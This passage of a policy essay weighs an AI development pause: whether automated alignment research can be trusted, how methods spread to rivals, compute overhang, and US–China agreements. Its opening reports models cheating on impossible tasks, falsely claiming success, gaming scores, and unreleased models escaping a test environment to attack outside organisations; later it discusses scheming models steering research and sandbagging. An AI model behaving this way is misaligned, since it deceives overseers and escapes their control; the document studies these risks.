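Models already cheat when they can't succeed honestly. Bowkis and colleagues cite tests with impossible coding tasks, in which Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat 45 percent of the time and GPT-5.5 falsely reported success 29 percent of the time. In Anthropic's first experiment, some agents worked out the correct labels by changing one answer at a time and watching the score, which none of the researchers had foreseen. In a more serious case in July 2026, IFP reports, several unreleased OpenAI models broke out of a test environment and attacked outside organisations, including the AI company Hugging Face. According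 to the interview with Kokotajlo, the models attacked Hugging Face to find an answer key.

Chen and colleagues found much less cheating, in 39 of 1,601 attempts (2.4 percent). In most of these, an agent resubmitted an unchanged method to try for a higher score by chance. But Opus 4.8 did the research, approved the code beforehand and confirmed the suspected cases afterwards, so any blind spot it had would have affected all three. Chen and colleagues also note that their agents were not trying very hard to avoid detection.

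A scheming model would be a worse problem, because it could ignore evidence against itself, steer people away from methods that would expose it, or design its successor to share its aims. Bowkis and colleagues examine a plan in which each model provides the evidence that the next one is safe, and they stress that this works only if the first model isn't scheming. A pause that began after a scheming model had taken over much of the research would stop new models but leave the scheming one doing the alignment work. The UK AI Security Institute's *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?*, which draws on 25 expert interviews, describes ways oversight could get worse as models improve. If it does, developers might find it harder to tell whether a scheming model is doing their research.

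### Too little time, or nobody to trust

People who say it is too late to pause may mean that too little time remains, because dangerous systems are close and alignment research needs years. Or they may mean that the AI systems available to do the research are no longer trustworthy. A longer pause solves the first problem but does not by itself make the systems trustworthy.

Suppose there is a one in five chance that the models' alignment work is worthless and nobody notices. With Gan's 75 percent risk at full speed, those cases contribute 15 percentage points of risk (0.2 × 75), and a longer pause cannot reduce that, because the extra months only produce more worthless research. The other cases contribute 60 points, which a longer pause can greatly reduce. Bad research could also shorten the pause, since people who believe the problem is solved will want to resume development.

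A developer that has lost trust in its newest model can go back to an earlier one. The AI Futures Project's nine-month rule for research models would do this automatically. The AI Futures Project also suggests fine-tuning models on AI research tasks to check whether they are deliberately underperforming on tests of that ability, and an older model should be less able to fool such checks. Sonnet 5's work on Opus 4.8 is encouraging because a weaker model improved a stronger one. But the two models were only two points apart on the Epoch Capabilities Index, and researchers already knew how to measure all the faults. The older model may also share the newer one's problem if the company trained both in the same way.

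**Human checking.** Wen and colleagues spent far less time verifying the agents' methods than it would have taken to invent them. Chen and colleagues made checking easier by having each agent describe its method in a short paper before it saw any results, so that it couldn't revise the description to fit them. But a person who spent an hour on each of the 1,601 papers would still need about 40 working weeks. A longer pause helps, provided that the AI researchers don't produce papers faster than people can read them.

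Developers can also measure how reliable the checking is. Bowkis and colleagues propose that one team have an AI agent hide errors in a set of research papers while another team tries to find them. If the second team misses a third of the planted errors, the developer has some idea of how many real errors are getting through. Reviewers could also practise on finished projects, as long as the results appeared after the model's training data ended. Developers don't need a pause to do any of this, and it would be much more useful to know how reliable the checking is before one starts.

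**Independently trained models.** A model from another company is less likely than a copy of the automated researcher to share its hidden aims, and may notice errors that all the copies miss. The models will still overlap considerably, because companies use similar methods and much of the same public text. Once a strict halt begins, nobody can train a new model as an independent judge, so developers would have to use their competitors' existing models and show them research that companies normally keep secret.

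A more radical answer is to stop relying on automated researchers. Carlsmith discusses a proposal by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares to use the pause to raise human intelligence and leave alignment to the enhanced people. Carlsmith expects most versions to take more than a decade, because biological research is slow and the enhanced people would still have to do the alignment research afterward. A detailed computer emulation of a human brain could work faster, but the technology also seems far off without a lot of help from AI. Both options would probably need a long pause because people don't trust AI to do the research, and Carlsmith doubts that governments could keep one going for several decades.

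### Why safety research is hard to separate

A pause that allows alignment research but forbids capability research needs a way to tell them apart. Anthropic's experiment shows how hard this is. It scored methods by how much of a strong model's performance a developer can get despite poor training labels. A method that scores higher helps people supervise AI smarter than they are, but it also helps developers get more capability out of a model when good labels are scarce. Anthropic suggests using such methods to train automated researchers to judge fuzzy work, which would make them better researchers in general.

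The same is true of several faults that Chen and colleagues studied. A model that invents fewer facts, admits what it doesn't know and ignores instructions planted by strangers is safer, and customers will pay more for it. A regulator would also know much less than the company about what a given experiment was for, and a company that wanted to continue capability research could usually find a safety reason for it.

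The AI Futures Project would prefer that companies publish the safety research that counts towards their minimum share of compute, so that auditors mostly wouldn't have to decide whether it is really safety research. Alternatively, the group suggests, auditors could estimate how much a company would gain by using the results in its main models, and the regulator could adjust the safety share accordingly. This would allow more secrecy, but the auditors would need to be nearly as expert as the company's own researchers. A company could also meet its obligation by donating the compute to outside safety nonprofits.

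Plan A goes further and requires companies to publish how they build and train their models, along with nearly everything else that happens in their research data centres except customers' conversations. *Total research transparency would be nice* describes this openness as the main way the countries involved would decide what to regulate. It would also make automated researchers' work easier to trust, because outsiders could repeat experiments and have their own models look for errors. Competitors would also see the published methods, and one critic of the plan wants to restrict advanced AI research to people with security clearance. Another participant in that discussion replied that such secrecy would make it harder for the public to assess AI's risks and developers' safety cases. If developers can't be sure that their automated researchers are honest, that is a strong argument for letting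 many people see the research.

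## How ideas reach competitors despite a halt

When a company halts development, its competitors can keep learning from what it has already done. Diffusion, the spread of methods and capabilities from the leading developer to others by any route, largely determines how long the leader can pause before another developer catches up.

### How methods get out

Ideas reach competitors most openly through published papers, which remain available during a halt. A halt could also lead companies to publish more. The AI Futures Project's minimum shares would require companies to publish most of their safety research, some of which would also help competitors build more capable models.

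When researchers change jobs, they take what they know with them, including what didn't work. A long halt gives capability researchers a reason to move to a company or country where they can continue their work. There is little public evidence about how much knowledge spreads this way, and most of what people remember from an old job never comes before a court. Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) does mention a 2024 case in which the Justice Department charged a former Google engineer with stealing AI trade secrets and sharing them with two Chinese companies.

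A halt can't recall weights that a company has already published. It also wouldn't stop a company from publishing models it had already finished, unless the rules covered releases as well as training.

Distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of a stronger one, only requires access to the stronger model, so it can continue for as long as the leading company serves customers. A halt could make it easier. In Gan's scenario customers normally get 45 percent of compute, so a pause that gave them all of it would more than double the capacity on sale. If the company also released its best internal model to keep its chips busy, competitors could start distilling that one too.

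Some methods spread because a company's public demonstration shows others that the search is worthwhile and roughly where to look. The Chinese company DeepSeek, for example, released its reasoning model R1 within months of OpenAI's first. DeepSeek may not have rediscovered the methods entirely on its own. According to Just Security, the White House adviser David Sacks said there was "substantial evidence" that it had distilled OpenAI's models. A halt can't undo a public demonstration, but it also doesn't reveal results that a company has kept secret.

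Theft of weights or code is the fastest route. The AI Futures Project warns that American companies are far from secure against a foreign government. A halt would give them time to protect the models they have instead of producing better ones to steal. The group thinks a pause spent improving security could leave the United States with a larger lead over China when AI becomes superhuman.

### A follower that closes part of the gap each month

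Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, combines all these routes in one term. Let *F* be the leader's capability and *B* the follower's, on the same scale as before, where 0 is the Automated Coder and 1 is top-expert-dominating AI. The follower's monthly progress is

own research + δ × (*F* − *B*)

The follower closes a fixed fraction δ of its gap with the leader every month through diffusion. Its own research also speeds up as it gets more chips and better models. If the follower overtakes the leader, diffusion stops.

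In Gan's model, the leader starts at 0 and the follower at −0.058, the level the leader had reached six months earlier. Diffusion closes 10.6 percent of the gap each month (δ), which initially adds 0.058 × 0.106, or about 0.0062 a month, to the follower's level. The follower's own research adds 0.0014, so diffusion supplies about 81 percent of its progress at first.

If the leader halts and the follower keeps up this speed, it will draw level in less than eight months. But there is less left to copy as the gap narrows. Solving Gan's equation month by month gives the following path:

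| Months after the halt | Remaining gap | Monthly progress from diffusion | Monthly progress from own research |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.058 | 0.0062 | 0.0014 |
| 3 | 0.038 | 0.0041 | 0.0018 |
| 6 | 0.023 | 0.0024 | 0.0022 |
| 9 | 0.010 | 0.0011 | 0.0027 |
| 12 | 0 | 0 | 0.0032 |

The follower closes about 60 percent of the gap in the first six months and takes another six to close the rest. Its own research more than doubles in speed over the year, but not soon enough to make up for the decline in progress from diffusion.

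Gan's estimate that China would take 12 months to catch up matches the AI Futures Project's estimate of about a year, but the two aren't independent. Gan took both the American lead and the year from the AI Futures Project, then chose the diffusion rate that made them consistent. The AI Futures Project puts the lead at four to eight months and expects catching up to take longer than that because China gets much of its progress from American models and methods.

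The equation is still useful for finding out what else must be true if the estimate is right. In a simpler version where the follower's own research stays at a constant speed, Gan's result for the catch-up time divided by the lead can be written as

−ln(1 − *s*) ÷ *s*

where *s* is the share of the follower's progress that comes from diffusion. If the lead is eight months, a catch-up time of a year requires *s* to be 58 percent. The required share rises to 80 percent for a six-month lead and 94 percent for a four-month lead. Anyone who thinks the lead is short and also expects a year of breathing space has to believe that the follower does very little for itself.

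Papers and distillation can reasonably be treated as a steady flow of ideas to competitors, but theft is sudden. A competitor that stole the leader's best model weights could close most of the gap in a day if it had enough chips to run the model. If the chance of such a theft were 3 percent each month, the chance of at least one during a 12-month halt would be about 31 percent.

### How far behind the followers are

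The best public evidence on the lead comes from open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. Analysts usually take the best open model's score on a test and look up when a closed model first reached it. Epoch AI finds that open models have trailed closed ones by an average of four months since January 2026, compared with three in its earlier estimate. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) puts the Chinese model Kimi K3.1 Pro 93 days behind on 3 December 2026, and Amazon's Ergo 177 days behind.

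How far open models lag behind the leading ones depends on the test. When Moonshot launched Kimi K3.1 Pro in October, the testing company Artificial Analysis gave it 55 points, ahead of recent models from OpenAI and Google and behind only Claude Opus 5.5, at 58 (Willison 2026, *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*). But *How far behind are open models?*, which uses 17 benchmarks, finds a lag of about four to six months on public tests and eight to ten on private ones. The private tests are probably the better guide, because developers can train for a public test, deliberately or by accident.

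These figures are a rough measure of the lead between countries because Amazon is American, some Chinese companies keep their weights secret, and American companies have unreleased models that are missing from public tests. If the true lead were three months and diffusion supplied 80 percent of the follower's progress, the simpler formula would give a catch-up time of six months.

A follower's steady lag behind a moving leader also can't show how fast it would catch up if the leader stopped. Interconnects, a newsletter about AI models, describes open models as being in "perpetual catch-up" because the best closed models keep making new tasks possible. A follower could stay four months behind indefinitely either by copying everything or by doing all its own research at the leader's pace. After a halt, the follower that copied would slow down and never quite catch up, while the one that did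 its own research would catch up in about four months.

The amount of compute that followers use offers some further evidence. Epoch AI estimates that Moonshot trained Kimi K2.5, released in January 2026, with 5.8 × 10²⁴ operations. OpenAI's GPT-5, released less than six months earlier, used about 6.6 × 10²⁵, roughly eleven times as many, and scored only 2 points higher on Epoch's index.

If the compute needed for a given capability falls to a third each year, ordinary progress would explain a factor of only about 1.7. Distillation could explain some of the rest, because the follower's total doesn't include the compute a stronger model uses to produce training data. Epoch calls its GPT-5 figure speculative, though, so part of the difference may be error.

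More efficient methods normally help a leader as well as its followers, since the leader can use them to train a stronger model. A halted leader can't do that, but followers can still use them to reach its level with less hardware.

How much hardware they need matters for Gan's result. In the main scenario, the follower's own research runs at only 13 percent of the leader's speed when both have equally good models. Under Gan's square-root rule, that is what it would achieve with 1.7 percent of the leader's compute. Gan also tries faster followers, all six months behind at the start:

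| Follower's research speed, relative to the leader's | Initial progress from diffusion | Time to catch a halted leader |
|---|---|---|
| 0.13 | 81% | 12.0 months |
| 0.27 | 61% | 9.1 months |
| 0.42 | 41% | 7.6 months |
| 0.71 | 0% | 6.0 months |
| 1.00 | 0% | 4.4 months |

Training Kimi K2.5 took about 9 percent of the compute estimated for GPT-5. A follower with 9 percent of the leader's research compute would work at about 30 percent of the leader's speed and catch up in roughly nine months. One training run is a poor measure of a country's research capacity, but a 1.7 percent share looks low for a country with several companies training models of this quality. Nine months seems at least as plausible as 12.

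In Gan's model, a leader that slows down rather than halting keeps its lead if it devotes at least 0.86 percent of its compute to capability research. That share is enough to match the follower's own research at the point where the follower would catch up and diffusion would stop. If the follower works at 30 percent of the leader's speed, the minimum rises to about 4.4 percent.

### The dispute over distillation

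The US government's claims about distillation imply a high diffusion share. In a September 2026 advisory, *Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies*, the NSA, CISA and FBI accuse DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba and three other companies of extracting billions of tokens from American models since late 2024. The agencies say distillation is the core of these companies' strategy and greatly shortens their development times. The companies allegedly hid their identities by using resellers and sharing premium subscriptions among teams of developers. The agencies also say Moonshot trained Kimi K3 on a significant amount of output from Claude Fable 5.

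The agencies' list of models that DeepSeek supposedly distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3 can't be right as written. It includes GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which came out in August and September 2025, months after R1, according to Epoch AI's data.

That looks more like careless drafting than a false accusation, because other evidence supports the general claim. Just Security reports that in 2024 Microsoft researchers saw people allegedly linked to DeepSeek taking large amounts of data through OpenAI's API, and that Google later documented attempts to extract Gemini's abilities. Reuters' *China Taps US AI Models To Train Homegrown Rivals* (2026) draws on more than 300 Chinese documents, including papers, patents and company disclosures, which show developers finding increasingly sophisticated ways to train on American models' output.

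China's foreign ministry called the accusations unfounded and credited the country's progress to "high-level technological self-reliance", according to ABC News' *China hits back at US claims of 'malicious' AI distillation* (2026). The commerce ministry defended distillation as a common and neutral technique that American companies also use. It had earlier claimed that many American companies have trained on output from Chinese models, according to Chen and Li's *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* (2026), an article in the state-run Global Times. Both ministries' answers could be true if Chinese companies do distil American models but gain little from it.

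The amount the companies gain is what matters for a pause, and nobody has published a good measurement of it. The American agencies count millions of requests, but that count doesn't measure how much the requests improved the companies' models.

The United States has more time to pause if the American agencies are right, because companies that depend on distillation would slow down once they had little left to copy. But a pause could last little longer than the present lead if the foreign ministry is right about self-reliance. Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, said in September that China distils American models and "can never get ahead". In Gan's equation, distillation alone can never put the follower ahead, but the follower also does some research of its own, which eventually takes it past a leader that has stopped.

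### Leaks from an automated laboratory

When AI does much of the research, a company can make discoveries faster than it publishes or sells them. If METR is right that Anthropic is improving its models at 1.9 times its earlier rate, a six-month lead now contains about as much progress as 11 months used to. Somebody who stole everything the company knew would gain correspondingly more.

Followers gain more from diffusion as takeoff proceeds. By month 12 of Gan's full-speed scenario, the leader's capability is 0.29, up from 0.10 six months earlier. A follower still six months behind would trail by about 0.19, more than three times the gap at the start. At the same diffusion rate, its monthly capability gain from diffusion would also be more than three times as large.

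Ideas may also be easier to steal from an automated laboratory. Human researchers keep part of what they know in their heads, so a thief who copies their code may not understand why it works. AI agents leave written records of nearly everything they try, including failures. A thief could copy these records and have other agents study them.

A competitor that distils the leader's research models gets an automated researcher of its own, which can keep making discoveries after there is nothing left to copy from the leader. If the leader uses its best research models only internally, competitors can't distil them and would have to steal them. This is a reason not to force companies to release their internal models when a pause begins.

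Followers are also automating research, which makes them less dependent on the leader. In Gan's table, a follower that can keep pace through its own research catches up in six months instead of 12, and one with as much research capacity as the leader catches up in 4.4 months. Automated researchers still need chips, so a follower with few chips would not catch up that quickly. But a pause after research automation has begun probably gives the leader less time before followers catch up than the same pause would have when people did the research.

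A competitor's progress also weakens the case for leaving most of the slowdown until the end of the takeoff period. Gan estimates an 80 percent risk of catastrophe worldwide if both countries race at full speed. The risk rises to 97 percent if only the leader limits its monthly risk, and to 87 percent if only the leader restricts research to older models. Both rules slow the leader mostly at high capability levels, which gives the follower time to reach those levels too. These results assume that the follower never slows down and learns about safety only half as fast as the leader does at full speed.

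### Protecting the lead

The three US agencies recommend that companies make copying harder by watching for unusual patterns of use, sharing information about suspicious customers, and subtly altering their answers to anyone they suspect of distilling. The agencies also describe Chinese companies spreading their requests across many providers, switching when one blocks them, and checking the quality of the answers for signs of interference. Altered answers could also mislead customers whom a company wrongly suspects.

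Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, argued in April that distilled models' abilities may not last as companies get better at preventing distillation, according to Axios. A pause would give companies more time to improve their defences, but competitors could keep the model output they had already collected.

In Gan's model, halving the diffusion rate lengthens the catch-up time from 12 to 14.9 months, so security that stopped half of all leaks would delay the follower by only about three months. Slowing the follower's own research by a quarter lengthens the catch-up time to 13.5 months.

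Gan finds that if the leading country pauses for as long as it safely can and spends the time on safety research, the worldwide risk falls from 80 to 29 percent. If the diffusion rate is halved, the pause can last longer and the risk falls to 18 percent. These figures assume that whichever country finishes first ends the danger from the other's AI. If the follower's AI instead remains dangerous until the follower also finishes, the risk with a pause is 94 percent at the original diffusion rate.

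In that case, the leader should want its safety research to spread. The 94 percent falls to 47 percent if the follower adopts half of the leader's safety progress on top of its own. Keeping capability methods secret while publishing safety methods would combine the benefits of secrecy and sharing, as far as companies can separate the two kinds of methods.

Secrecy also makes outside checks harder. Planned Obsolescence, a blog by a METR employee, describes how METR prepared a report on the risks inside several AI companies. METR had to explain why each fact it wanted to publish mattered to the risk of misalignment, and the companies could remove whatever they liked. For months, only a few people at METR could discuss the material. A pause with similar secrecy would leave most outside experts unable to judge whether the safety research was working.

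### Sharing everything by agreement

Plan A, a proposed agreement between the United States and China, would open nearly all AI research to outsiders, who could also run any experiment that a company's own researchers can run. The model weights would stay secret, even from the company's researchers.

Planned Obsolescence favors the idea because outsiders would no longer have to guess in advance which facts will matter. Experts at competing companies, who have the knowledge and the motive, could point out violations as they happened. Companies would also find it much harder to build secret loyalties into models that governments or armies use. But regulators might not act on a dangerous result even if they see it, especially if they have already approved the work.

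The same author admits that total transparency would wipe out some of the world's most valuable trade secrets and much of the American lead. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) sees this as one reason China might agree, since a country that is behind gains from an enforced tie. The United States would be worse off for having accepted the tie if the agreement failed, because a rival that was already level would take the lead as soon as it secretly resumed development, while one six months behind would first have to catch up.

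Plan A therefore combines openness with control over hardware. The two countries would jointly control the supply of new chips, locate existing ones and inspect each other's data centres. They would also agree on a limit for AI capability and raise it together. According to Astral Codex Ten, the AI Futures Project estimates that inspectors could find 98.5 percent of existing chips, and that a secret project using the rest would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage.

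However, the secret project would get the published methods without having to develop them, and so would everyone outside the agreement. Astral Codex Ten warns that methods and chips may improve until a university's computers are enough to train a dangerous AI, and then no agreement of this kind could work. Publishing capability research could make this happen sooner, though the AI Futures Project thinks companies would do less of that research if they had to share the results.

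The AI Futures Project doesn't recommend that the United States unilaterally open all its research, but notes that this judgment depends on whether Chinese companies would steal the methods anyway, in which case secrecy would protect little. Planned Obsolescence predicts that governments will settle for outside auditors with deep access to the companies. Auditors seem the better choice for a country pausing alone, because they can check safety research without giving every capability method to a competitor that is still racing. Full openness makes more sense once both countries have stopped and can count each other's chips.

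## Computing power that accumulates during a pause

Unless a pause on AI development also covers hardware, factories keep making chips and companies keep installing them. A developer then ends the pause with more compute than it had at the start, and can put all of it into development at once. Researchers call this extra capacity a compute overhang. According to Gan, Bostrom lists it among the ways a pause can backfire, because development after the pause could be faster and more dangerous than if nobody had paused.

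Research automation makes an overhang more useful, because extra chips can run more automated researchers as well as more experiments. Under the square-root rule, four times the chips would double the speed of research by people and quadruple the speed of fully automated research.

Gan assumes that compute doubles every six months whether or not a company has paused. A real pause would probably slow this growth, because companies buy many of their chips to develop new models. But they would still need chips to serve customers, and a company expecting a short pause would have good reason to stock up for the restart.

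### What a year of new chips makes possible

After a year's pause, a developer in Gan's scenario has four times as many chips, so an eighth of them can do the capability research that half of them did before. Compute keeps growing at the same rate, so in every later month an eighth of the developer's compute equals half of what it had a year earlier. The developer can therefore use an eighth of its compute to follow the research path it would have taken without the pause, reaching each level of capability exactly a year late.

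Gan's formulas also give results for pauses of other lengths that start at month 0, the Automated Coder milestone:

| Length of pause | Chips compared with the start | Share of compute needed to repeat the old path | Length of takeoff after the pause if half of compute goes to capability research |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 times | 50% | 18 months |
| 6 months | 2 times | 25% | 14.4 months |
| 12 months | 4 times | 12.5% | 11.2 months |
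| 24 months | 16 times | 3.1% | 6.5 months |
| 36 months | 64 times | 0.8% | 3.6 months |

After a year's pause, a developer that again uses half its compute for capability research makes up more than half of the delay, reaching top-expert-dominating AI only 5.2 months later than if it had never paused. If it keeps to the old schedule instead, it frees three eighths of its compute for safety research or for customers.

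### Putting the new chips into safety research

Gan calls this kind of plan learn-then-replay. In the safest version, which has a 2 percent risk of catastrophe, the developer does only safety research for a year and then keeps seven eighths of its compute on that research.

The plan's main attraction is that it keeps the hazard within Gan's ceiling of 0.049 a month even if safety research is only 69 percent as productive as Gan assumes. Without any safety research, the final model would have a hazard of 5.6 a month. At 69 percent productivity, the research divides this by about 114, just enough to meet the ceiling. The risk of catastrophe is then 8 percent, compared with 75 percent at full speed in the main scenario.

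The chips stored up during the pause account for only part of the reduction in hazard, because safety research has diminishing returns. If no new chips had arrived during the year of waiting, the developer would have had half its compute for safety research afterwards instead of seven eighths. By Gan's formulas, the final hazard would then have been about 1.7 times the ceiling, still far lower than at full speed.

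Customers get nothing for the first 30 months, but they lose only 13 percent of the value they would have received over five years at full speed. The loss is small because most of the value comes late, when there are more chips and better models. If the takeoff period lasts 36 months at full speed instead of 18, customers get nothing until month 48 and lose 43 percent.

A company would find this plan hard to finance. In Gan's model, the company's stock of chips doubles every six months while it sells nothing for two and a half years, so a government or very patient investors would have to pay for the chips. In a milder version, the company keeps only the usual 5 percent of compute in safety research after the first year and gives the rest to customers, who then lose 4.7 percent of five-year value. But this version meets the ceiling only if safety research is 8 percent more productive than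 Gan assumes.

Both versions also depend on early lessons applying to later models. If half of that knowledge loses its value over the takeoff period, even the safer version needs research to be more productive than Gan assumes.

### When the research teaches nothing

In Gan's model, a pause can reduce risk even if safety research achieves nothing. The developer waits 12 months while its stock of chips grows, then resumes using half of them for capability research. It gets through each later level of capability faster than it would have without the pause, so it spends less time operating each dangerous model.

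If the pause starts at month 0, waiting adds 0.028 to the total hazard, and faster progress afterwards removes 0.201. The risk of catastrophe falls by 4.7 percentage points, from 75 to about 70 percent. Waiting adds more hazard if the pause starts later, because the model is more dangerous by then. For a pause that starts at month 12.8, the two amounts are equal, and any later pause raises the risk.

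The table compares this with a developer that repeats its old schedule. All the results except the first figure in the last column come from putting other dates into Gan's formulas.

| Start of 12-month pause | Risk if the developer repeats its old schedule | Risk if it uses half of its larger chip stock |
|---|---|---|
| No pause | 75% | 75% |
| Month 0 | 76% | 70% |
| Month 6 | 77% | 70% |
| Month 12 | 80% | 74% |
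| Month 15 | 87% | 83% |

When safety research works, racing ahead increases the risk because it leaves researchers fewer months to learn. It raised the risk after Gan's early safety pause from 15 to about 20 percent. If researchers learn nothing, the extra months from slower progress only add danger. In that case, the safest way to reach top-expert-dominating AI in this model is to get there as fast as possible.

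That conclusion assumes that step hazard, the danger of creating stronger models, is proportional to the speed of progress, so gaining a given amount of capability is equally dangerous whether it takes a month or a week. *Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2024) relaxes this assumption in a model of technology in general, where the danger per month rises with speed to the power ζ. The danger of making a given amount of progress then varies with speed to the power ζ − 1, so going faster makes no difference if ζ is 1 but adds danger if ζ is greater than 1.

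The 2025 version of *Existential Risk and Growth* concludes that the growth rate with the least risk is usually positive and may be high. But a passage from the paper, quoted in 2PM's *Strategy* (2026), makes an exception for danger that rises more than proportionally with the rate of experiments.

A small change in Gan's assumptions would reverse the result. Suppose development at the original speed is as dangerous as before, but step hazard rises more than proportionally with speed. By Gan's formulas, the benefit of a pause at month 0 disappears when ζ is about 1.6. If ζ is 2, the pause raises the risk from 75 to about 78 percent.

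There is good reason to think ζ is greater than 1 in an automated laboratory, because people can check only so many changes a month. Claude already writes code faster than Anthropic's staff can review it. If development speeds up further, more changes will go into the next model without a proper check. The overhang is therefore a poor argument for a pause that isn't expected to produce useful safety research.

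### How a secret restart gets faster

A pause by one country can last only about as long as its lead. An agreement between countries can last much longer, which gives chips more time to accumulate. Each country then has to worry about how quickly the other could restart in secret.

Gan models a 36-month pause by two countries, one six months behind the other. If the follower secretly resumes development at the start, it needs 12 months to reach the leader's frozen level. If it waits two years, it has 16 times as many chips and its own research runs four times as fast. It still copies from the leader at the original rate, so its catch-up time falls by only about half, to 5.74 months. Anyone who watched only the two countries' AI models would see no change during the wait, because the gap between them stays the same.

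Gan then asks whether both countries would still want the agreement. In arbitrary units, cooperation is worth 2.5 to each country, a successful secret restart 3.2, and an open race 1.0. If inspectors catch a secret restart in time, the other country restarts too and both race. A secret restart stops being attractive when the chance of catching it in time is at least 32 percent, which is (3.2 − 2.5) ÷ (3.2 − 1.0).

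As the catch-up time shrinks, inspectors have less time to reach that 32 percent, so monitoring must be more intensive. The countries won't give up more than 1.5 for it, which is how much better cooperation is than a race. In Gan's example, that limits monitoring to at most 0.056 detections a month.

| Months into the pause | Time the follower needs to catch up | Detections needed per month | Would both countries pay? |
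|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 months | 0.032 | Yes |
| 6 | 10.3 months | 0.037 | Yes |
| 12 | 8.6 months | 0.045 | Yes |
| 18 | 7.1 months | 0.054 | Yes |
| 24 | 5.7 months | 0.067 | No |

Cooperation holds until month 18.9, when the catch-up time falls to 6.89 months. If a country needs two months to restart after it discovers cheating, cooperation ends at month 10.9. If monitoring costs twice as much, the agreement can't begin.

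Two changes make cooperation last longer. If the countries also commit to the same amount of safety research and verify it, cooperation becomes safer and therefore more valuable, so it holds until month 25.5. If monitoring costs half as much, cooperation holds until at least month 31.8. A country that started cheating after that could not catch up before the 36-month pause ended, so Gan's comparison no longer applies.

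The direction of these results is more reliable than the dates. Gan chose the values and the monitoring cost for illustration, and some changes to the example make cooperation end much sooner. If the two countries are equally capable and a 12-month lead would be decisive, it ends at month 12.4. Gan also tries the much higher risks from the takeoff scenario, where an open race has an 80 percent chance of ending in catastrophe. A country that discovered cheating would rather keep waiting than join such a race, so its threat to restart wouldn't deter cheating. After 6.1 months of safety research the threat becomes believable, but the agreement holds only until month 10.4.

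A 32 percent chance of detection is also very low for something this dangerous. It is enough to make cheating not worthwhile for a government that cares only about expected gains, but about two thirds of attempts would go undetected. On the other hand, Gan assumes that overtaking the frozen leader is valuable in itself. If only the race to top-expert-dominating AI matters, the follower gains less than it seems to, because in this example the leader still reaches that AI first after its scheduled restart.

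The rules for inspectors would have to become stricter as chips accumulate. A promise to detect cheating within ten months is good enough at the start of a pause, when catching up takes 12 months, but it is too slow by month 12.

### An overhang that builds up for a decade

Plan A, the proposed agreement between the United States and China, would create a far larger overhang. Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* calculates that the world's compute would grow about 100-fold from 2030 to 2033, and another 100-fold by 2040. It uses the AI Futures Project's estimate that ten times as much compute makes a takeoff about five times as fast. A takeoff that would otherwise take a year would take about two weeks if the agreement collapsed in 2033, and about a day if it collapsed in 2040.

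Gan's square-root rule gives a smaller speed-up. Under that rule, 100 times as many chips would shorten the year to about five weeks, and 10,000 times as many would shorten it to about four days. Neither leaves much time to test new models, and a government might not notice a four-day takeoff until it was over.

Better methods would accumulate along with the chips. Plan A lets researchers publish new methods while regulators decide which are too dangerous to use, so a country that broke the agreement could start using all the forbidden ones at once. More companies and countries would also have enough chips for a fast takeoff.

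How much the accumulated compute matters depends on how dangerous AI would be without an agreement. Forethought points out that if a takeoff is already 99 percent likely to kill everyone, a faster one can't make things much worse. But if the risk is only 10 percent, because a shortage of compute would have kept progress slow, the agreement could create the danger it was meant to prevent. The AI Futures Project accepts that unused compute could lead to a very fast takeoff, but considers this less of a problem for a pause by one country, which would be much shorter.

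### Limiting the supply of chips

The most direct remedy is to make fewer chips. This looks feasible because, as Astral Codex Ten points out, only a few companies can design AI chips, among them Nvidia in the United States and Huawei in China. Plan A already includes some control over supply. Buteau's *ai 2040 is a governance plan not a forecast* describes how governments would auction permits for new computing capacity and pay the proceeds to citizens. But the permits would still allow the hundredfold increases that worry Forethought.

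An agreement would last longer if compute grew more slowly. By Gan's formula for two equal countries, cooperation would hold until about month 22 if compute doubled every year, compared with month 12.4 if it doubled every six months. A complete freeze would stop the catch-up time from shrinking, provided that nobody had secret factories.

Forethought would go further and ban new data centres and chip factories, then let capabilities rise slowly through better methods. One commenter on the AI Futures Project's announcement of Plan A proposes something similar and thinks that tight limits on chips alone could gain 15 to 30 years in many cases. Another commenter notes that an overlooked but very efficient method would do more damage if chips were abundant than if their number had grown slowly.

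The main drawback of having fewer chips is that extra compute can make AI safer. Developers with plenty of chips can use large models that reason in readable text, while a shortage gives them more reason to use compact models that reason in internal numbers nobody can read. Secret projects can also obtain better methods more easily than hardware. Forethought suggests favouring methods that work only at a large scale, which a small secret project couldn't use. Fewer chips would also leave less computing power for customers and for the automated safety research that a late pause depends on.

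Forethought isn't sure which approach is safer but would start by limiting hardware, because that decision is easier to reverse. Governments could allow more factories if they needed more chips, but if they had too many, they would have to destroy very expensive data centres, and few would agree to do that. This is a good argument for acting early, but it weakens with each year of construction, and limiting new hardware wouldn't remove the chips that already exist.

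### Converting chips to inference only

Countries could instead keep their chips but make them unable to train new models. One way would be to slow the connections between chips, since training a large model requires them to exchange far more data than serving customers does. In Plan A, as hardlyworking1 describes it in *Executive summary*, each country first declares its chips. The world then pauses all training, probably with checks that the chips are doing only inference, and resumes it after a long negotiation.

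Customers could keep using existing models, so this costs much less than switching the chips off. But the equipment and inspections have to be ready in advance. The AI Futures Project warns that without preparation, each country might have to shut down most of its AI chips for a while. Inspectors would also have to find chips that a country hadn't declared.

Converting chips to inference only has a bigger weakness in a late pause, because automated researchers need only inference. Thousands of them could keep developing new methods for use after the pause. The conversion therefore reduces the training capacity that accumulates, but not the research labour, unless inspectors also check what the models are working on. A country that breaks the agreement could also reverse the conversion, and the time this takes is the only extra warning its rival gets.

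### Threatening to destroy each other's compute

The AI Futures Project's answer to the overhang is mutually assured compute destruction. As Forethought describes it, nearly all American data centres would be in Mongolia, where China could easily destroy them, and nearly all Chinese ones would be in Canada, within reach of the United States. The chips would also stop working unless they regularly received an encrypted message from the other country. If either country cheated, the other would stop sending the messages and destroy the cheater's data centres.

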